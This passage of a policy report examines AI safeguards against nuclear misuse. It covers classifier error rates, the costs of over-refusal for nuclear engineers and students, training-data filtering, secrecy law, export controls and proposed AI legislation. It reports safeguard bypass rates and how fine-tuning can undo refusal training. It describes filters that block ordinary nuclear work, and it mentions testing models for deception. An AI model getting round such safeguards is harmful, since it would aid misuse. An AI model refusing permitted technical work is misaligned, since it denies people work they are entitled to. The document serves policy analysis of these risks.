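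The classifier flagged none of the 80 benign prompts, but that is too small a sample to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of benign conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the true false-positive rate could be as high as roughly 4 per cent. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which is more than the test can support. The miss rate is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent.

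Even these ranges may be too narrow. They assume that the prompts were independent, but prompts generated from a common set of examples tend to be alike. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to revise the classifier. A classifier will usually do better on prompts used to revise it than on new ones.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

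Concerning conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in the test set, where they make up 73 per cent. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the benign ones. These numbers are invented, but the 1 per cent is well within the range consistent with the test results. At the measured detection rate, the classifier would flag about 9 of the 10 concerning conversations. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 benign ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be concerning.

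The classifier in this example is 99 per cent accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.99 per cent accurate, since it would be wrong only about the 10 concerning conversations. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when misuse is rare. The number of false alarms for each correct one matters more, as does what happens to the people who are wrongly flagged.

A second review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it clears 99 per cent of them and keeps nine in ten of the real ones:

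| | Concerning | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by the classifier | About 9 | About 1,000 |
| Still flagged after a second review | About 8 | About 10 |

Nearly half of the remaining alarms are now real, and a human analyst could read all 18 in a morning, but one more conversation goes undetected.

Something similar happened when Anthropic deployed its classifier. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used what it calls hierarchical summarisation to review several flagged conversations together, and with that context the system correctly identified them as harmless. A question about a country's uranium stockpile may look suspicious alone, but much less so alongside questions about a ceasefire and the oil price.

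The second review helped because it used information that the classifier lacked. If both stages evaluated the same text in the same way, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would clear few false alarms. The second review also can't catch anything the classifier didn't flag. If someone spreads a project over many questions, none of them alarming alone, the classifier may never flag any of them, so reviewing flagged conversations together solves only part of the aggregation problem.

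Anthropic reports that the classifier also caught concerning conversations in real use. Its example is its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This was a fair unannounced test, but Anthropic gives no count, and prompts written to be concerning are probably easier to recognise than those of someone hiding his purpose. To measure the miss rate in real traffic, reviewers would have to read a sample of conversations the classifier had passed. When only one in 10,000 is concerning, that sample would have to be very large.

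### Developments since August 2025

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. The software may well be easy to copy, but Anthropic's blueprint assumes that each developer also works with the NNSA, which requires staff time and the agency's willingness. Adoption is voluntary. Developers can also build filters from their own evidence, as Amazon did for radiological topics.

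Anthropic's access to the NNSA became uncertain after President Trump ordered U.S. agencies on 27 February 2026 to phase out its technology. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's AI*, Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. The NNSA statement that Salem quotes does not mention the classifier. Anthropic could keep running the existing classifier without the NNSA's help, but it would have more trouble updating the indicators because it can't judge for itself which new questions touch on secrets.

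In July 2026, Anthropic was recruiting analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026). It has also rebuilt the more general classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are separate from the NNSA classifier, and Anthropic has published more about how well they work than about how well the NNSA classifier does.

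The first version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries. The new version has two stages. A probe that takes little computation screens every exchange using the numbers the model computes internally as it answers. Suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, which evaluates the user's message and Claude's answer together. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe only passes exchanges on and never refuses them.

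The new version adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. It refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries over a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. The developer reported these figures itself, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics combined, so they do not show how well the system handles nuclear questions. Testers have bypassed model safeguards in published tests. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports a recent case involving ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

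### What over-refusal costs in nuclear work

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is an average over all of Claude's users, few of whom ever ask about uranium, so the rate for nuclear engineers could be much higher. In a hypothetical million harmless queries, 1,000 come from nuclear engineers. At 0.05 per cent, the system refuses 500 of the million. If 100 of those refusals went to the engineers, the system would be refusing a tenth of their queries while the overall rate remained 0.05 per cent. Developers would need to publish separate rates for nuclear subjects to show whether this happens.

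Classifiers and data filters for nuclear content could affect many people who work on nuclear power. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in IEEE Spectrum that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered AI tools this year and that most have accepted. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) gives examples from reactor development. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check its designs and help with permit paperwork. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, uses AI every day and says it speeds up the drafting of safety documents, which leaves his team more time to develop and test safety measures. Researchers at the University of Wyoming plan to have a language model pass data between established programs that simulate how heat moves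 through nuclear fuel.

A filter that reacted to words such as "fuel", "enrichment" and "simulation" would obstruct all of this. The line between benign and concerning topics is easy to get wrong, even in a news story. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the NNSA classifier would flag as concerning, although Anthropic lists nuclear energy among the benign subjects.

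Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse ordinary nuclear engineering coursework, and students, unlike engineers at a national laboratory, have no employer who can arrange an exception. Policy researchers face a different problem because their work is openly about weapons. They cannot assess an arms control proposal without discussing what it is meant to prevent. The news conversations that the NNSA classifier wrongly flagged were similar to this work.

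The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it only sends the conversation for review, the user loses some privacy but may never notice, whereas blocking the message stops the user's work. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* tells users whose messages were blocked that the filters are still being refined and sometimes catch normal content. Masnick, writing on the blog Techdirt in June 2026, describes a milder response, in which Claude Fable 5 passes suspicious-looking requests to an older model. The user would then get a somewhat worse answer instead of none, but might not know how much worse.

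Overcautious filters can also weaken security by driving users away. If a model keeps refusing a researcher's questions, the researcher may switch to one with fewer safeguards, and the stricter model's developer then has less chance to notice real misuse in the remaining traffic.

### Why a provider's classifier cannot protect open-weight models

A provider's classifier works because every message passes through the provider's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer, and the developer never receives the conversation. The developer can publish a classifier along with the model, but nobody has to install it. The developer also cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, because it has no control over the copies people have already made.

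Developers can instead build protection into the model, usually by training it to refuse harmful requests after it has learned everything else. This protection tends to be shallow, and the training seems to hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that a fairly small amount of further training can consistently undo existing methods. Even harmless further training can undo them by accident, for example when a company adapts a model to its own documents.

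The value of the NNSA classifier therefore depends on what other models a user could turn to. The classifier can stop or expose a careless person who asks Claude. A small group that knew about it could choose the most capable model without such a filter. A government with a secret programme would have even less reason to use a foreign company's chatbot, since it could run an open-weight model in its own laboratory.

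### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tests filtering a subject out of a model's training data, a safeguard that stays with the model wherever it is used. The idea is that a model that was never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for someone to recover later. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried this with biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

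The training text was filtered in two steps, much as the newer classifiers screen conversations. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist and passed those with fewer than two, which were more than 90 per cent of the total. A small classifier then checked the rest. In the last phase of training, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36 per cent of documents, but adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 per cent. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

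O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on everything. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). On the stricter of two tests of the unwanted biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no overall loss on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, more than ten times the amount earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtered models still did worse on the biology than the unfiltered one.

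This is a strong result for small models, but O'Brien and colleagues report several limits. More training would cost a determined adversary little, though they suspect that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time. A filtered model can still use a passage on the subject if it is included in the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the subject helped with this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood every attack. Training the models on false biology gave no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the unwanted material. All the tests used multiple-choice questions or a variant of them, and the models were much weaker than good open-weight models of similar size.

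Several large developers had by then mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

### Whether filtering would work for nuclear knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* did not test nuclear subjects, but there is some reason to expect its filtering method to work on them. Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can pick up a hostile tone from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. Technical details about nuclear weapons are precise facts of this kind.

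The most sensitive nuclear facts are secret, so most of them should not be in public training data. A filter would mainly remove published science, much of which reactor engineers also use. The more it removed, the worse the model would be at legitimate nuclear work, and for an open-weight model this loss would be hard to reverse. If a classifier wrongly blocks a message, by contrast, the user can rephrase it or complain. A filter also could not remove the mathematics and general physics from which a capable model might work out missing facts.

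Web search weakens filtering further, because an agent can look up what its model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. That is a good answer when the agent is only fetching a fact, but it is less convincing when the agent reads forty papers and works out which to believe, because a search engine doesn't give that kind of help.

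The same weakness could be useful to a provider that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dual-use knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. A reactor engineer whose employer had vouched for them would get full answers, while an anonymous user would get answers from a model not trained on the subject. Students and independent researchers would still need some way to qualify for access. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone running one can give it whatever documents they have.

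## Secrecy law, export controls and AI regulation

Developers adopted most of the model safeguards described so far voluntarily and can drop them. Nuclear secrecy law and export controls are compulsory, but lawmakers wrote them for people who know what they are disclosing and to whom. Newer AI laws apply directly to developers but leave them considerable freedom in how they test for nuclear risk.

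### Restricted Data

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, without any official decision.

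The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or what sources they used. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied it to parts of a laser enrichment process that an Australian company, Silex, had developed privately. Read literally, the third category would also cover much ordinary reactor engineering, which is legal to discuss only because the government declassified most of it decades ago.

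### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of the law began in 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*. He had never held a security clearance and had compiled the article from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March.

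Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster, an effect now called uplift. He decided that the possible harm was grave enough to justify stopping a magazine from printing the article.

The case never reached a final ruling. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur that contained similar information, and the government gave up. An appeals court dismissed the case, and the article appeared that November. No higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally classify something a private citizen worked out alone, and the question could arise again with an AI model.

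### If a model works out a secret

Suppose a user asks a model to reconcile forty open papers, and the model reaches a correct conclusion about weapon design that is still classified. On the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the answer is Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen, even though neither the user nor the AI company knows this.

It is hard to say who has committed a crime. The Act's main offence of disclosing Restricted Data requires a person who either intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, which carries up to life imprisonment, or has reason to believe the data will be used that way, which carries up to ten years. A model can't be prosecuted because it isn't a person, but a user who sends its answer to a foreign weapons programme could be. A student who posts the answer online because it looks interesting probably lacks the required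 state of mind, although the government could still seek an injunction, as it did in 1979.

The developer's legal position depends on what it knows. A company doesn't normally read an answer before the user does, so it would seldom have reason to believe anything about that answer. This would change if the NNSA told the company that its model produces accurate weapon design information and the company released the model anyway. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against asking the NNSA to test the model, a bad incentive that compulsory testing would remove.

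The legal status of the model itself is also unsettled. If a model reliably produces a secret, someone could argue that its weights contain Restricted Data. A company could move a closed model onto a classified network, but thousands of people might already have copies of an open-weight model.

Only people with clearances can check whether an answer is secret, and confirming that it is would give the secret away. US officials therefore have a policy of neither confirming nor denying classified information that appears in public. A company with cleared employees can learn more in private, but its uncleared engineers may have to fix a problem that nobody is allowed to describe to them. The NNSA's list of risk indicators for Anthropic's classifier was a way around this problem.

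### Free-speech objections

US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. An order to block every AI answer that might contain Restricted Data would be a far broader prior restraint than an injunction against one article, and much of what it blocked would be public science.

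The government could reply that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, declined to hold that the company's chatbot output was speech. But readers also have a constitutional interest in receiving information, and a physicist who publishes a paper written with a model's help is clearly engaging in speech. The government could more easily defend a narrow rule about specific weapon design information than a ban on a subject. The First Amendment restricts the government, so companies that choose to refuse questions about weapon design don't raise the constitutional problem. That is one reason voluntary safeguards have been easier to introduce than legal ones.

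In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The precedent may not extend to open-weight models, because nobody reads a model's weights to exchange ideas.

### Part 810 and nuclear know-how

US companies also need permission to share some nuclear knowledge that isn't secret. The rules, which the NNSA administers, are in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to technology and technical assistance for foreign nuclear activities, such as building a reactor or running a fuel plant. Companies have a general authorisation for many activities in approved countries. They need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy for other countries, and for enrichment and reprocessing anywhere.

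Part 810 defines technical assistance to include instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. This is close to what proliferation specialists call operational assistance, and an American engineer who gave such help to a foreign enrichment plant without approval would break the law. The regulation doesn't cover publicly available information or the results of fundamental research, so most general knowledge is exempt.

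Whether it reaches an AI model depends on which model, and on what the model does:

- A general model's weights aren't technology for a particular nuclear activity, so Part 810 probably doesn't control them. A model trained on a reactor company's private designs is different, because someone could use it to recover those designs.
- A model's answer may draw only on public sources and still contain advice that nobody has published. It is unclear whether the exemption for public information covers advice of this kind. It is equally unclear whether a company "assists" a foreign plant if it doesn't know that the plant is its customer.
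- An agent may run controlled nuclear software on an American server for a user abroad. The software never leaves the country, but the results do, and the results may themselves be controlled technical data.

The third problem will probably come up first, because agents already run simulation codes. Regulators have faced a version of it with computer chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that month to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Those chips never reached the user, and neither did the software on the American server.

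Part 810 works best when a nuclear company or laboratory runs the AI system, because these organisations know their users and already have export lawyers. It should apply fairly naturally to a tool built from the old reactor documents that the Prometheus project is collecting, including when a foreign employee uses the tool inside the United States. It works poorly for a public chatbot with millions of anonymous users.

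### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their export controls. Supplier states formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. The group keeps two lists. One covers items made especially for nuclear use, and exporting any of them requires IAEA safeguards. The other covers dual-use items, such as certain machine tools. Both lists include related software and technology.

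The lists take legal effect only through each government's own export rules. The group changes them only by consensus, which is difficult to reach when the United States, Russia and China are all members. The lists also exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. An open-weight model that anyone can download is arguably in the public domain, so the lists are least likely to cover the models that are hardest to control.

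The supplier lists matter more for the physical goods that a model can't provide. A model might help an engineer design a part, but the engineer still needs a machine tool or a special alloy to make it, and export officials can refuse to license those. AI weakens these controls only if it helps buyers disguise an order or make the part from uncontrolled goods. Allison and Herzog had this worry about 3D printing.

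The government can also use export law to restrict AI models directly and quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to block access to new Anthropic models for a time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congressman Ted Lieu identified the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and said they were blocked because of their hacking ability, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. If the NNSA found that a model was dangerously good at weapons physics, the government could presumably try to block access to it in the same way, but it could do little about a model already available for download.

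### AI rules that name nuclear harm

Several newer rules explicitly mention nuclear and radiological harm. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties, which are binding whether or not they sign the code. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

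California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report on new models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help in creating or releasing a nuclear or radiological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. Illinois's SB 315 also names nuclear or radiological harm.

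China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is guidance from a national standards committee. Its second version, released in September 2025, warns that extremists could use AI to get knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum fine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Assess and reduce the risk, report to the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
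| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Attorney General; $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California, but with incident reports within 72 hours | State Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services; $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
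| China's framework | None | Recommendations only | None | Second version, September 2025 |

The rules differ in which steps towards a weapon they cover. The EU code refers to the design, development, acquisition and use of weapons "or materials", so it plainly covers help with obtaining nuclear material. The Californian definition refers to creating or releasing a weapon. Helping someone smuggle enriched uranium, as in the nuclear half of Amazon's trial, would fall under it only if the smuggling counted as part of creating a weapon. A dirty bomb would probably kill fewer than 50 people, but the clean-up might well cost more than $1 billion.

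Triggers based on computing power also miss small specialist models. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, that gives

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} \approx 4 \times 10^{22},$$

which is more than 2,000 times below the Californian trigger. A surrogate model would be smaller still. These laws suit the worry about general models well enough, but not the worry that someone might build a specialist tool. None of them restricts a foreign government's weapons programme, and SB 53 explicitly leaves out the lawful activities of the US federal government.

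Even so, the rules seem to have kept nuclear risk in companies' plans. OpenAI stopped setting nuclear thresholds in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four risks as the EU code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Like Google DeepMind's joint threshold, the CBRN tiers don't guarantee a separate nuclear test. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework drawn mainly from the EU code and partly from SB 53, so companies can evidently use much the same document for both.

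California may soon tighten its law. In November 2026 a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel also suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies to keep them independent. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Newsom called the plan "a template" for federal rules. State-licensed auditors could check whether a developer followed its own framework, but without federal clearances they couldn't judge its answers about weapon design.

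### Federal testing

President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 was the most specific federal order on testing AI for nuclear risks. It required the Department of Energy to build facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data where necessary. The facilities were to have automated tests, a way for human experts to red-team models, and the legal and technical means to bring in government, open-weight and proprietary models quickly.

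The memorandum's present status is unclear. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that led to it and told officials to review what agencies had done under that order. The NNSA's work with Anthropic continued for some time afterwards, but outsiders can't tell whether the Department of Energy ever built the permanent programme. Members of Congress have since proposed to create one by law, which suggests they don't think the memorandum is enough.

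Trump's order on voluntary pre-release access, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", appeared the day before OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June 2026, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CBS News reported that the order's testing framework was still unpublished in September, but other coverage suggests that it focuses on cybersecurity. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes it as a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) links to coverage of the order as setting up "voluntary cyber reviews". A model could therefore pass the government's newest review without being tested on nuclear questions.

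Semafor's columnist argues that the secrecy is justified because the reviews give the government an early look at cyber abilities it would want to keep private anyway. He concedes that people would have little confidence in secret approvals of new medicines or cars. The case for secrecy is stronger for nuclear tests than for cyber tests, because the questions may contain Restricted Data. But neither argument explains why the government should hide which subjects it tests.

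The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

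The government has relied on private auditors instead. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Brundage (2026) argues that better auditing is needed because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. But like Anthropic, a private auditor would still need the NNSA's help to judge answers about weapons.

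### Mandatory classified testing

Two bills would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing AI models. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations before releasing it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have 90 days to start standardised tests, some of them classified. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, or face steep daily fines.

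The ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, is narrower. It would set up a seven-year programme in which the national laboratories test whether advanced models can generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill would apply to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. The department would report to Congress annually. KDXU mentions no power to block a model's release, so the bill would mainly produce information.

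That is worth having, since so little exists. Jacobs said that nobody wants another Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania power station, but reactor accidents have little to do with the spread of weapons. The programme would be more useful if Congress told the laboratories whether to look for accident risks or proliferation risks.

Classified testing targets the knowledge and design steps. It is the only proposal here that could answer Khlaaf's objection, because the government could see the training data and write tests of reasoning as well as recall. It would also prevent a political quarrel like the one over Anthropic from ending nuclear-risk testing of a company's models. A testing programme could start with open-weight models, because the government hardly needs the company's cooperation to test them.

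Keeping test results secret would not increase public confidence, though publishing the less sensitive details of each test would partly solve this. A store of every leading company's weights would attract spies, which is a serious problem, but for most purposes testers could work on the company's own secure systems or use a copy that only answers questions. Speed also matters, because a mandatory review that took a year would either delay harmless products or come too late.

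### Who should run the tests

The most ambitious bills of late 2026 would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Don Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would embed government evaluators in AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on private verification bodies and has no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July included civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

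The Department of Commerce is a sensible regulator for most AI risks but an awkward one for nuclear risk. An earlier Senate proposal, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, suggested the Department of Energy as one possible overseer because it already handles Restricted Data and runs the national laboratories. A Commerce regulator would need to borrow Energy's staff. Most of the SAFE Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem.

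### Published thresholds and hazard levels

A regulator also needs a standard to test against. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

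*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned proposal, is modelled on nuclear regulation. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on and publish a scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models. Developers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable if they knowingly hid serious risks.

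The comparison with nuclear facilities breaks down because a model's ability to help design a bomb can't be measured the way radioactive material can. The Department of Energy categorizes its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. A facility's starting category depends largely on the amount of each radioactive material inside, which engineers can weigh and compare with a listed limit. Training operations are easy to count, but they measure a model's cost better than its danger. The proposal would check the levels against real incidents, which makes sense for cyberattacks because there have been many in 2026. But there is no publicly known case of AI-assisted nuclear theft or bomb-making to check them against.

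A published threshold could still be useful if it described consequences instead of test questions. Amazon's threshold, for example, describes what a non-expert could do with the model's help and reveals nothing secret. A government could publish a threshold and the required response while keeping the nuclear test questions classified. This would make it harder for a company to drop nuclear risk from its policy, as several have in effect done.

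Federal AI rules may leave out nuclear threats. A 2024 Senate framework covered them alongside biological, chemical and cyber threats (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 lists chemical and biological threats but not nuclear ones, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. If it displaced the relevant parts of SB 53, the United States could have less law on AI and nuclear weapons than it has now.

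### Control of training data

China's framework goes furthest on training data. Its first version, from 2024, advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. A law requiring this in the United States would raise First Amendment problems if it covered published science, and the technical limits of filtering would also apply.

The US government has more control over what it releases itself. In the late 1990s Congress ordered officials to re-examine declassified records because some contained Restricted Data released by mistake. Agencies could do a similar check before turning a large archive into training data, and it should consider what a model could infer from the whole collection. This would cover practical experience that engineers have written down. It wouldn't withdraw anything already published, and overly cautious reviewers would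 withhold experience that reactor builders need.

### Stronger material security

Unlike the other proposals, better protection of nuclear material is useful whichever AI model an attacker has, and even if AI doesn't help the attacker. An amended international convention, in force since 2016, already requires its parties to protect nuclear material and facilities, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to keep weapons and related materials from non-state actors.

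This could cost less in new reactors, where security and inspection can be planned before construction. The National Academies' event *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* was to discuss how AI could help designers compare options, for example with digital twins. Critics usually complain, with some justification, that this makes nuclear operators pay for a risk that AI companies create. A government could settle the question of who should pay with a levy on AI developers.

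| Proposal | Step it addresses | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory classified testing | Knowledge and design | Finding out what models can do | Secret results; slow reviews |
| Published thresholds | Deciding when to add safeguards | Holding closed-model developers to a standard | No agreed measure of nuclear capability |
| Control of training data | Knowledge, including recorded experience | Archives not yet public | Removes useful science |
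| Export controls | Equipment and expert help | States that buy abroad | Weak on public chatbots and open weights |
| Stronger material security | Access to material | Non-state actors | Doesn't stop a state with its own fuel cycle |

If Congress wanted to act on the nuclear problem alone, the ATOMIC Act would be the easiest place to start, since it requires no agreement on thresholds and would show whether stricter rules are justified. Its prospects are uncertain. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), so Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. In September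 Trump said that existing authorities give the government adequate tools, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Wiblin thinks measures already popular in both parties have the best chance. The ATOMIC Act might be one of them, since it has a Republican sponsor and its testing programme would have no power to block anything.
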